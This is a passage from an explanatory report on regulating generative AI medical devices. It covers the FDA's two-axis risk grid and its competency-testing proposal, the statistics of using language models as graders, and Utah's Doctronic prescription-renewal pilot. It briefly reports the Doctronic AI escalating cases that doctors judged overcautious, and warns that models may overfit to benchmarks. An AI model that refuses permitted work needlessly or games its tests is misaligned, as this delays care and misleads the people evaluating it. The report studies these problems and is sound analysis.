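| Possible outputs | Two, each with a fixed instruction | Any text |
| Standard for judging an output | A reading centre's grade of the same eyes | The opinions of clinicians, who may disagree |
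| Follow-up care | A specialist's examination, or another screening in a year | None, unless the clinic arranges it |

The trial's results were easy to interpret because the system answered a single question with one of two outputs. Every patient could count towards the sensitivity or the specificity, and every wrong result was either a false positive or a false negative. A test of 900 patient messages would spread the same effort over hundreds of different questions, and the errors could range from a clumsy phrase to a fatal dose.

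The clinic can restore some of these features. It could let the system answer only questions about a few common drugs and pass everything else to a doctor. It could have the model choose among replies that doctors have already approved instead of writing its own. Either change would make testing much easier, but it would also remove much of the reason for using a generative system. Follow-up would restrict the system least. The next day, a nurse could phone everyone who had received advice about a dose. This would catch some errors in time, but not those that cause harm within hours.

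A reference standard is harder to establish for a reply to a worried patient than for a drug's maximum dose, which a clinic can look up. No independent check can identify the one correct reply, so testers have to rely on clinicians' judgement, and clinicians differ over what a good reply should include.

### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device

UpDoc, the diabetes product on which the Congressional Research Service and Innolitics seem to disagree, has most of these features because its language model does not choose the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how it works. A clinician first sets a treatment plan for a patient with type 2 diabetes, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports blood-sugar readings, meals, symptoms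 and insulin taken, by typing, talking or chatting. Software separate from the language model computes the next dose from the clinician's rules.

The clearance letter and the maker's summary, published by the FDA (2025), describe further limits. The software can't change a dose by more than 20% at a time unless the clinician chooses otherwise. Repeated reductions prompt a clinician's review. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the software locks, without trying to interpret the symptom, and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

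UpDoc therefore gives patients insulin doses that no clinician has checked individually. But the clinician has approved the rule that produces the doses, and engineers can test a fixed rule far more thoroughly than a language model's advice. The FDA cleared the product based on software, cybersecurity and usability testing, without a clinical study.

The conversation can still cause harm if the software passes a wrong number to the dosing rule. If a patient says their blood sugar is 118 and the software records 180, the rule will calculate a dose for 180. The 20% limit restricts the harm from one such mistake, but repeated mistakes could add up. The decision summary doesn't report how often the software records a reading wrongly, which is the error rate that matters most for the generative part of the product.

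The FDA's records don't describe UpDoc as a generative device. *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), the agency's database entry for the product, lists it as a drug dose calculator. The decision summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but not AI or a language model. The description of UpDoc as using language models comes from the company, which announced in June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what it called the first software device with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

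On 10 June, the Congressional Research Service reported that no generative device appeared to have been authorised. The report came out about two weeks before the company's announcement, so it might have missed UpDoc. But in September, after UpDoc's claim was public, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device.

Innolitics may still be right about what the product contains. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, the consultancy cites a patent from UpDoc's maker that describes a language model handling the conversation while a clinical algorithm sets the dose. The FDA probably classifies UpDoc by the function it cleared, which is calculating a dose, while the company and Innolitics describe the technology around it. Either way, the clearance doesn't set a precedent for letting a language model make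 treatment decisions without review, because a language model doesn't make those decisions in UpDoc.

Even without an authorised device, patients see unreviewed output from generative systems. General-purpose chatbots answer health questions outside the FDA's authority, according to MedTech Dive. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative feature that gives wellness recommendations to users of its over-the-counter glucose sensors, and said that the feature did not need a premarket submission. The FDA's TEMPO pilot also exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. In these cases, regulators have allowed unreviewed release without first deciding that testing justified it.

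### Two axes of risk

A product like the clinic's system, in which the model itself composes the advice, has no close precedent. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, suggests judging the risk of such a product on a grid whose axes are the two scales mentioned earlier: how independently each function acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be.

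Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first axis:

- **Non-directive information**, such as a score for a patient's risk of heart disease.
- **Action-directing information**, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- **Action under a professional's supervision**, such as a prescription that the software issues with a clinician overseeing it.
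- **Fully autonomous action**, with no such supervision.

The second axis runs from limited to severe consequences. Innolitics places advice to put hydrocortisone cream on a poison ivy rash at the low end, and advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department at the high end. Both are only information, but a person who wrongly stays home with chest pain may die.

The FDA's main comparison is between two actions that software could take autonomously. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. A laboratory test has already confirmed the strep diagnosis, so the software only has to choose among a few standard drugs. The worst likely error is to prescribe one to which the patient is allergic, and a simple check of the record can catch many such cases. Clot-dissolving drugs can save a patient whose stroke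 comes from a blocked vessel but can kill one whose stroke comes from bleeding.

A maker can't lower a function's position on the first axis just by softening its wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't necessarily make it less directive. If the clinic's system tells the dizzy patient that people with these readings often do well on half the dose, it has directed an action, even if it adds a disclaimer.

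The FDA is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals, since patients are less able to judge an output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this to the independent-review criterion, which also depends on whether the user knows enough to evaluate the software's advice. The agency may apply the same reasoning to software that measures something or processes a signal. A blood-sugar value isn't an instruction, but a user usually can't tell when it's wrong.

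Escalation gets separate attention because a system can escalate too little or too much. Failing to pass on a serious case delays care, while sending every patient with a headache to hospital causes anxiety and unnecessary treatment, and patients may learn to ignore the system's warnings. A clinic therefore can't make unreviewed replies safe just by having the system tell everyone to see a doctor.

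### What the two axes leave out

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. More autonomous software gets less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. The first axis roughly tracks 1 − *s* in the earlier formula, the share of errors that get past a reviewer, and the second tracks how much harm each of those errors does. Neither axis includes the error rate *e*, so two systems that prescribe antibiotics for strep throat would occupy the same place even if one got one prescription in a hundred wrong and the other one in a hundred thousand.

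A regulator can therefore use a function's position to decide how much evidence about *e* to demand, but not to decide whether the function is safe enough to run without review. The position may also exaggerate how much difference supervision makes. If supervisors catch 30% of errors, removing them raises the number that get through from 70 to 100 in every 100, which increases the harm by about 43%. Moving from sore throats to strokes, by contrast, could multiply the harm of each error many times.

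The consequences axis also measures only the harm from wrong outputs, not the harm from waiting for a person to review them. In a stroke, brain tissue dies while the patient waits for treatment, so the stroke example combines the strongest reason to keep a doctor in the process with a strong reason not to wait for one. A regulator would have to compare the patients the software would harm with those harmed by delay, and the two axes provide no way to do this.

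The most practical criticism is that makers can't tell from the FDA's paper what they would have to prove. The FDA suggests that riskier functions need more evidence and describes several ways to test them. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) observes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much scrutiny each region of the grid would require, or how the regions correspond to Classes I, II and III. It also doesn't settle which generative functions are devices. The maker of the clinic's system could work out that advice on doses is action-directing and potentially severe, and still not know whether it needs 1,000 clean cases or 100,000.

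Makers normally derive the criteria for passing a test from a specification of what the product must do, but Lenz points out that the FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for a product whose outputs vary. Lenz thinks this question should come before any discussion of risk. The developers of IDx-DR, for example, could set thresholds of 85% and 82.5% because they had first defined exactly what a correct result was.

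The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy, and does not describe the evidence the agency will expect in future applications. The paper also leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out the ideas discussed, which include accepting more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The public comment period ended on 19 October 2026.

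Binding rules are not close, and even formal guidance may take a while. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance documents followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through decisions on individual products. If it does so again, the first authorisation of a device whose language model composes the advice will show other makers how much evidence was enough for one position on the grid.

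## Examining a generative device as a clinician is examined

The FDA's discussion paper suggests what kind of evidence each position on the grid would require, but not how much. The idea comes from medical training. No medical school tests a student on every situation a doctor might meet, and the FDA thinks it may be equally unreasonable to test a generative device on every possible input. Examiners test a sample of a student's abilities, and supervisors watch the student at work. According to Lenz, the models for the approach are medical training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

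Before launch, a device would go through two stages. In benchmarking, testers run the finished product on large, reusable sets of test cases without involving patients. In clinical confirmation, they test it in conditions closer to real care. Lenz considers these stages essentially verification and validation under new names.

A competency test differs from a random sample of old messages because examiners choose the cases. A random sample of 30,000 messages contained only about 150 from patients on the blood thinner, but an examiner can write 1,000 questions about that drug. However, the exam's mix of cases differs from that in real use, so its score doesn't estimate the failure rate in real use. The maker can correct for this only if it knows the mix of real messages and the exam questions are about as hard as real ones.

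### The ten elements

Innolitics describes ten elements that the FDA might have makers test, depending on a device's intended use and risk:

| Group | Element | What testers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | How soon the device escalates as a case develops, and whether it reassures or alarms too readily |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and to drift in long conversations, without refusing proper requests |
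| Safety | Calibration and deferral | Admitting uncertainty where evidence is contested or out of date |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Follow-up questions, and not settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Measurement and calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
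| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, no pressure on the patient, no encouragement of automation bias |
| Generalisability | Robustness and reproducibility | Consistency across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Subgroup performance | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| Agentic conduct | Agentic competencies | Safe planning, noticing when a tool fails, asking a person before irreversible steps |

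In a safety test, the dizzy patient might mention chest pain in the third message. The system passes if it immediately tells the patient to get emergency help. It fails if it keeps reassuring the patient because it has already attributed the dizziness to the new tablet. It also fails if it sends every dizzy patient to hospital, so testers need harmless cases as well as emergencies. Tests of scope also need to catch both too little caution and too much. To pass, the system must refuse to give a dose even when the patient pleads, but still be willing to say what the tablet is for.

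To assess clinical proficiency, testers could enter a patient's weight as 700 kg, a likely slip for 70. The system passes if it flags the weight and fails if it calculates a dose from it. A weight in pounds entered as kilograms would be harder to spot, because 154 is plausible in either unit, but it would make a weight-based dose 2.2 times the correct dose.

The two patients in the Oxford trial who described the same bleeding on the brain differently, one as the "worst headache ever" and the other as a "terrible" headache, would make a good test of generalisability. To pass, a system must direct both patients to hospital, and it must also recognise the emergency when the message comes from someone with limited English.

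If a system can take actions, the examination should cover them too. Suppose it sends a prescription and the pharmacy's software returns an error. To pass, the system has to check whether the order went through and ask a person before sending another, because simply trying again may give the patient a double supply. According to Covington, the FDA proposes no separate framework for agentic systems but asks whether they need additional evaluation and oversight.

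Combining the ten scores into one would be a mistake. A device that scores 99% on nine elements and 80% on recognising emergencies averages 97% but misses one emergency in five.

Innolitics welcomes the possibility of shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare devices on the same exam. The FDA recognises that public benchmarks have weaknesses, including contamination, poor representation of real patients, and saturation, where scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates good devices from better ones. According to an FDA summary of an advisory meeting, Badano, who works on evaluation at the agency's device centre, also warned that models may overfit to a benchmark, learning its particular data instead of the skill. Arnold & Porter report that the agency is considering whether independent third parties could maintain the test data. If they kept the questions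 secret, as licensing boards do, it would be harder for makers to train for the test, but also for outsiders to check whether the questions were any good.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA lists five forms of clinical confirmation, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure to the device. The first is retrospective evaluation, in which testers run the device on real inputs from past patients, adding synthetic cases where real ones are scarce. Old messages expose errors that an exam misses, because patients misspell drug names, ask three things at once and forget to mention their kidney disease, while experts who write exam questions tend to include all the relevant facts. Testers may also know how a case ended. If a dizzy patient turned out to have a bleeding ulcer, they can check whether the device would have sent that patient to hospital.

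An old record may, however, contain facts that nobody had when the message arrived, such as the next day's blood test, and a device that reads them will look better than it is. Shadow deployment avoids this problem by having the device answer live messages using only what the record contains at that moment. The software stores the replies without showing them to patients or the staff treating them. This also exposes faults in live data connections. If the drug list updates only overnight, the device will answer an afternoon question using a list that omits a drug prescribed that morning.

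The clinic could collect 30,000 shadow cases in three months without putting any patient at risk, and could compare the device's advice with its doctors' replies to the same messages. Graders could save time by reading only the cases where the doctor and the device gave different advice, but they would then miss every error that both made.

Shadow deployment, like tests built from old conversations, can check only one reply at a time. To test whole conversations, the FDA suggests standardised patients, the trained actors medical schools use to examine students. An actor might mention kidney disease only if asked about other illnesses, so the test shows whether the device asks about them. Each actor can present the same case to several devices, so the devices can be compared fairly. But actors know their cases thoroughly and can play only the cases someone has thought to write.

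The next form, clinician adjudication, returns to real cases, including combinations of illness that scriptwriters didn't think of. Qualified clinicians judge how the device handled each case, sometimes without knowing whether a person or a machine produced the answer. This blinding stops them from favoring or penalizing an answer because it came from AI, unless the writing style reveals its source. But the clinicians are judging the quality of the advice, which may not help the patient even when it is good.

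In a prospective study, researchers let patients or clinicians use the device and follow what happens, sometimes with a randomly assigned comparison group. They can find out whether patients misread correct advice, ignore it, or feel so reassured by a quick answer that they put off seeing a doctor. But even a large study will usually be too small to measure rare harms.

The FDA says it might not require a prospective study in every case. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for examples of when shadow deployment could provide enough evidence. A reasonable criterion is whether the result depends on how somebody responds to the output. If software extracts a number from a record and passes it to a fixed rule, shadow deployment can test nearly everything that matters. Shadow deployment wouldn't be enough for the clinic's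 unreviewed replies, because patients may misunderstand them.

### Several acceptable answers

IDx-DR's developers could count right and wrong results, but the dizzy patient's message has several acceptable answers. The system might advise the patient to measure their blood pressure now and phone in the morning, or book a same-day appointment. If the answer key contains only the first, a system that gives each answer half the time will score 50%, even though both are acceptable.

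The FDA suggests grading with rubrics that draw on clinical guidelines or that experts have validated. A rubric for this message might require a question about fainting, forbid advice to double the dose, and accept either plan. It allows for different wordings and reasonable differences of opinion. But it covers only what its writers foresaw, so graders also need to be able to fail a reply for a danger that isn't on the list.

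### An expert panel or a median clinician

Even a perfect rubric doesn't determine how many failures are too many. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports that the FDA suggests comparing a device with either a panel of qualified clinicians, whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice".

A panel of clinicians can set a much higher standard than the median clinician. Suppose each doctor gives seriously wrong advice in 5% of cases, and their errors are independent. A panel of three that decides by majority vote is wrong only when at least two members err, which happens in about 0.7% of cases. A device with a 3% error rate would be clearly better than the single doctor but much worse than the panel. Real doctors find the same cases hard, so the gap would be smaller, but a maker would still much prefer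 to have its device compared with the median clinician.

Patients don't normally have a panel to consult, which is a good reason to compare a device with the median clinician. However, a device that only matches the median is worse than about half of the doctors it might replace. The FDA also recognises that someone has to decide whether to compare a device with generalists or specialists. A device that answers questions about heart drugs might outperform most family doctors but few cardiologists.

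Neither standard is enough to decide whether the clinic can stop reviewing drafts. In the earlier invented figures, the system made serious errors in 2% of drafts, and a doctor's review reduced that to about 1.2%. If the median doctor, writing alone, makes such errors in 5% of replies, the system passes the FDA's test comfortably, but removing the review would still raise the error rate by two thirds.

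The discussion paper comes close to this point when it suggests that, depending on the intended use, a test might measure the performance of the clinician and device together or of the device alone. A maker that wants to release outputs without human review should measure both and compare them. For the patient alone at night, the device should still be compared with guessing or waiting.

### People and language models as graders

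The FDA wants makers to set their methods and pass marks in advance, and to use graders who are independent of both the maker and the developer of the foundation model. Automated graders are attractive because expert graders are expensive and, as Badano noted, their judgements are subjective. According to Innolitics, the discussion paper would apply the independence requirement even "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model). Innolitics infers that a model may grade if it is independent and qualified, and adds that people should first check its grades against a subsample they have marked themselves.

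Innolitics has campaigned for model graders since 2024 and helps makers build them. It suggests that experts could mark 1,000 of 10,000 reports to train a model that then grades the rest. Its own method has engineers and radiologists audit the grader's decisions and accept more than 95% of them, while a second model also checks the grader.

A 95% acceptance rate isn't reassuring when errors are rare. If 1% of replies are dangerous, a grader that passes every reply is right 99% of the time but catches none of the dangerous ones. The important measure is *g*, defined earlier as the share of dangerous replies that the grader catches. But 1,000 marked replies would contain only about ten dangerous ones, too few to estimate *g* precisely. If the grader caught seven of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for *g* would run from about 35% to 93%.

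False alarms cause a further problem. Let *f* be the share of all replies that the grader flags, *h* the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, and *p* the true error rate. Then *f* = *gp* + *h*(1 − *p*), so

*p* = (*f* − *h*) / (*g* − *h*)

Suppose the grader flags 3.5% of replies, with *g* = 70% and *h* = 3%. The device's true error rate is then about 0.75%. But if *h* is really 2.5%, just half a percentage point lower, the error rate is about 1.5%, twice as high. Such mistakes in measuring the grader matter even more when the device's errors are rarer, because nearly all the flags are then false alarms.

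Even a grading model from another company may not be independent of the model it tests. Badano warns of "inter-model leakage", or contamination between the two. The models may also share errors, such as the same outdated dose.

A language model can therefore be a useful grader when it checks replies against something definite, such as a dose table, and when people have measured *g* by planting errors of each important kind. It can also sort replies for human graders, who then read everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes. It shouldn't be the only judge of whether a reply left something out, because checkers like those Fox and colleagues tested miss most omissions.

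### How far the licensing analogy holds

Innolitics reports that the FDA cites three articles for the competency approach: a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in JAMA (2026), and articles by Patel and Blumenthal in JAMA Health Forum (2026) and Freyer and colleagues in Nature Medicine (2025). Emanuel also co-wrote the essay arguing that doctors who correct AI will soon make some care worse. The two positions are compatible, because a system that works without a doctor's corrections needs some other proof of competence.

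Bressman and colleagues went further in JAMA Internal Medicine, proposing that AI tools could be licensed as advanced practitioners. Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner* summarises the argument that existing device rules suit narrow, well-defined tasks and that licensure would be more agile. The FDA describes its own approach as inspired "at a high level" by how physicians train and qualify, but it isn't proposing to license software.

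The analogy first requires that exam results predict how a candidate will handle questions that weren't on the exam. They do this fairly well for people, because human abilities tend to correlate. A candidate who can diagnose a rare adrenal disease can almost certainly tell pounds from kilograms, so examiners needn't check. Language models' abilities are more uneven. *Should FDA Require Clinical Licensure* (2026), a Medscape article reposted by Awesome Capital, cites McCoy on their "fragile frontier", meaning that a model can do exceedingly well on one test and fail badly on another. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, but the later models in the Oxford trial still often chose the wrong next step, even when tested without human participants.

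Defenders of the approach can reply that the FDA's ten elements test different abilities separately for this reason. That is a good reply, but it weakens the original argument. If a good score on one skill is weak evidence of ability in another, examiners have to test many more skills than the small sample that is enough for a doctor.

An exam is also only part of the evidence about a doctor. In the United States, new doctors usually spend at least three years in supervised practice, where senior colleagues see how they handle real patients. In shadow deployment, a device can answer more messages in months than a trainee would in years. But supervisors see how a trainee's decisions affect patients, while a device in shadow deployment affects nobody. Trainees also learn from correction, whereas a maker that corrects its device has a new version to test.

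Doctors have personal reasons to be careful even when nobody is checking, since they can be sued or lose their licence. Software has no such reasons, so a person or company has to answer for its mistakes. Lifeboat Foundation's *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, a repost of an editorial on the proposal by Bressman and colleagues, says it is difficult to identify the responsible party and to find enough regulatory expertise. A company might test more carefully than any individual would if courts or contracts made it pay for every injury its product caused. However, DHInsights notes that it is unclear how a comparison with the average clinician would fit with questions of liability.

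The biggest difference is that one model can advise far more patients than one doctor can. Suppose 100,000 patients with kidney disease ask about a drug that is dangerous for them, and 1% of doctors don't know about the danger. If the patients ask different doctors, about 1,000 will get dangerous advice, and a second doctor could correct it for many of them. If they all ask one model with the same gap in its knowledge, nearly all 100,000 may get dangerous advice, and a second copy of the model would probably give the same advice. If only one model in 100 has the gap, the expected number of patients who get dangerous advice is the same, but the harm comes all at once.

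Testing is also more worthwhile when a model is widely used. One well-chosen question can reveal the model's gap before any of the 100,000 patients write in, and the maker can then fix every copy. To find the same gap among doctors, examiners would have to question each one. A model can also sit an exam of 30,000 cases, which no human could, and for a product with a million users the 1,000 hours of grading would cost very little per person. A widely used model should therefore face a much longer exam than a doctor does, with a higher pass mark.

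### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice varied widely. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the respondents.

The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, supports combining benchmarks with clinical confirmation but objects to the word "competency". It wants makers to test systems on specific tasks under defined conditions of use, and to report where a system is reliable, where it isn't and what remains uncertain. It also wants industry and standards bodies to help develop the tests, and asks the FDA not to presume that software is riskier because patients use it.

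Much of the first disagreement is about wording. The tasks the Chamber lists, such as gathering information and recognising when to escalate, closely match the FDA's elements. But the Chamber is right that a general claim of competence encourages people to trust a system with tasks nobody has tested. Its objection about patients is weaker where a reply takes effect immediately. The Chamber argues that the risk depends on the safeguards between an output and a clinical decision, including any qualified reviewer, but the clinic would be removing that reviewer.

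The American Medical Association (AMA) calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. It rejects licensing AI as a physician, answering the title question of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* with "Not AI". This doesn't rule out examining AI as rigorously as a physician is examined. Separately, Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices able to perform a doctor's duties.

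According to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, healthcare providers want makers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Makers know their products best, but they also gain the most if those products pass. A regulator could require makers to pay for the tests and take responsibility for the results, but have someone else do the grading.

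The Chamber's demand for task-specific tests would be hardest to meet for the kind of product the competency approach is meant for. A maker can test every task only if it can list them all, and the clinic could list them only by restricting the questions its system answers. Without that restriction, some patients will ask for tasks that no examiner has tested.

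## Withdrawing review in stages: Utah's automated prescription renewals

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to ask an AI system made by Doctronic to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Utah restricts the system to this task. At first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The state plans to withdraw that review in three phases if the results are good enough.

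The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Utah's legislature lets this office suspend state rules for a company for a limited time, to learn whether the rules need changing. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months, as long as Doctronic follows the agreed procedure.

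### How the system handles a request

A renewal goes through five steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name matches.
3. The system looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
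4. The system asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request to a doctor.

The system is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid painkiller. It can renew only drugs on an agreed list, which originally had 192 entries. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

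Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it to one of Doctronic's doctors. The system must escalate a request if it finds conflicting information, if the patient may be having complications from the drug, or if the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. The agreement doesn't give values for these thresholds.

These limits make the system more like IDx-DR, the eye-screening software, than like the clinic's drafting system. It can converse freely, but each conversation ends in one of two decisions, and a renewal only continues a treatment that a clinician once chose. The main danger is that the treatment is no longer right for the patient, for example because their kidney function has declined.

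### Three phases without pass marks

The agreement defines the phases by number of patients. The last column applies the 3/*n* rule, on the generous assumption that the doctors would catch any wrong renewal and find none.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Error rate that a clean record still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
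| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it | 0.24%, counting all 1,250 |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the sample |

After a clean phase one, the system could still make 12 wrong renewals for the next 1,000 patients, and the pharmacy would receive them before any doctor looked. This is less dangerous than it would be for the clinic's replies. Many patients who renew a prescription have some tablets left, so a doctor who finds the mistake two days later can often phone in time. Late review does little for someone who takes the first new tablet that evening and reacts badly to it. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them.)

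The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no numeric pass marks, such as how often doctors must agree with the AI before Doctronic can proceed. In phase one, the measures are the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed.

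Utah set numerical thresholds in later agreements. A comparison by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists the thresholds for Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric drugs. Doctors must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review in advance, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Legion could therefore pass with up to four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. If all of these were real errors by the AI, the 95% upper limits on its error rate would be about 3.7% and 1.6%, well above the limits if it had made no errors over the same number of requests.

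### Two hundred and fifty of what?

With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the average is about 1.3 patients per drug. Common drugs would account for most of the 250, so doctors might review no renewals for many of the others before phase two began.

In January, Medical Economics (2026) reported a stricter rule, under which doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state has since amended the agreement so that each medication group advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group. The office must still approve each move to phase two.

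The amendment is a large improvement. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, and if these are the groups, phase one will cover 2,250 prescriptions. A record with no errors would then put an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate in each class, whereas before the amendment it would have done so only for the average across all classes.

The 250 reviews are required for each class of drugs, not for each drug. The list puts about forty drugs in the cardiovascular class, so they would average about six reviews each. The class originally included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. Nearly all of the 250 reviews could have been for cholesterol and blood-pressure tablets, and flecainide would still have advanced to the next stage with them. The state has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list, which protects patients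 better than a few more reviews would have.

The amended rule also counts prescriptions, whereas the original agreement counted patients. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal. If a patient forgets to mention a kidney problem, the omission may affect every renewal decision for that patient. 250 prescriptions for 120 people are therefore weaker evidence than 250 prescriptions for 250 people.

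### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from phase one. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% overcautious.

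Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, although Fierce calls the sample small. A 91% agreement rate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 96% if doctors had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, and about 89% to 93% if they had reviewed 1,000.

At these percentages, the system would recommend 720 renewals and escalate 280 requests out of every 1,000. Doctors would question about 65 of the recommended renewals and consider about 87 of the escalations unnecessary. Unnecessary escalations take up doctors' time and delay patients' medicine, but they are safer than mistaken renewals. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

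Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. It has a financial reason to do so. At launch, it charged $4 for a renewal and offered a free video visit with a doctor to patients whom the AI didn't clear, so an escalation presumably costs the company more than it earns. But the additional renewals a retuned system approves are those the old version would have escalated, and the phase one record contains no approvals of that kind. A careful regulator would therefore restart the count for these renewals.

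### What agreement leaves out

When a doctor questioned a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it. Fierce reports that in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate, so the second doctor must have sided with the AI in about two thirds of the disputed cases. Getting a second opinion may well be fair to the AI, since some doctors ask for more tests than others. But the procedure could only raise the AI's score, because second doctors didn't review the renewals that the first had approved. If they had, and had objected to 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only 83% of all renewals.

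The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This suggests that many of the disagreements were ordinary differences of opinion. But if competent doctors disagree about several renewals in every hundred, their rate of agreement with the AI can't show whether it makes a dangerous error once in 100 renewals or once in 1,000.

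The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Even if they were conscientious, they were checking their employer's product, and they saw its recommendation first, which makes automation bias more likely. Suppose that 2% of the recommended renewals were wrong and that the reviewers noticed 30% of these, roughly what the doctors in Biro's simulation managed. The errors they missed, 1.4% of all recommended renewals, would count as agreement. At that detection rate, even 250 renewals without an objection would only rule out an error rate above 4%. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could test the reviewers with planted errors.

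The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, and using an independent doctor wouldn't solve that problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists information that a patient's full health record may contain but a dispensing database doesn't reliably show: kidney and liver tests, blood-pressure readings, a new diagnosis, a recent pregnancy, or a hospital's note that the patient should stop the drug. If the dizzy patient asked Doctronic to renew the blood-pressure tablet and didn't know that a test last month had found failing kidneys, the AI and the doctor would probably both approve, and the case would raise the agreement rate.

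Agreement rates also don't measure what happened to the patient afterwards. Under its agreement with Utah, Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but a patient who faints at home may never connect the fall with a renewal. The patient's regular doctor might make the connection, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the doctor isn't alerted to renewals and has to find them in the Surescripts data or hear about them from the patient.

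### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor reconsiders the dose, looks for side effects and new interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without this reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

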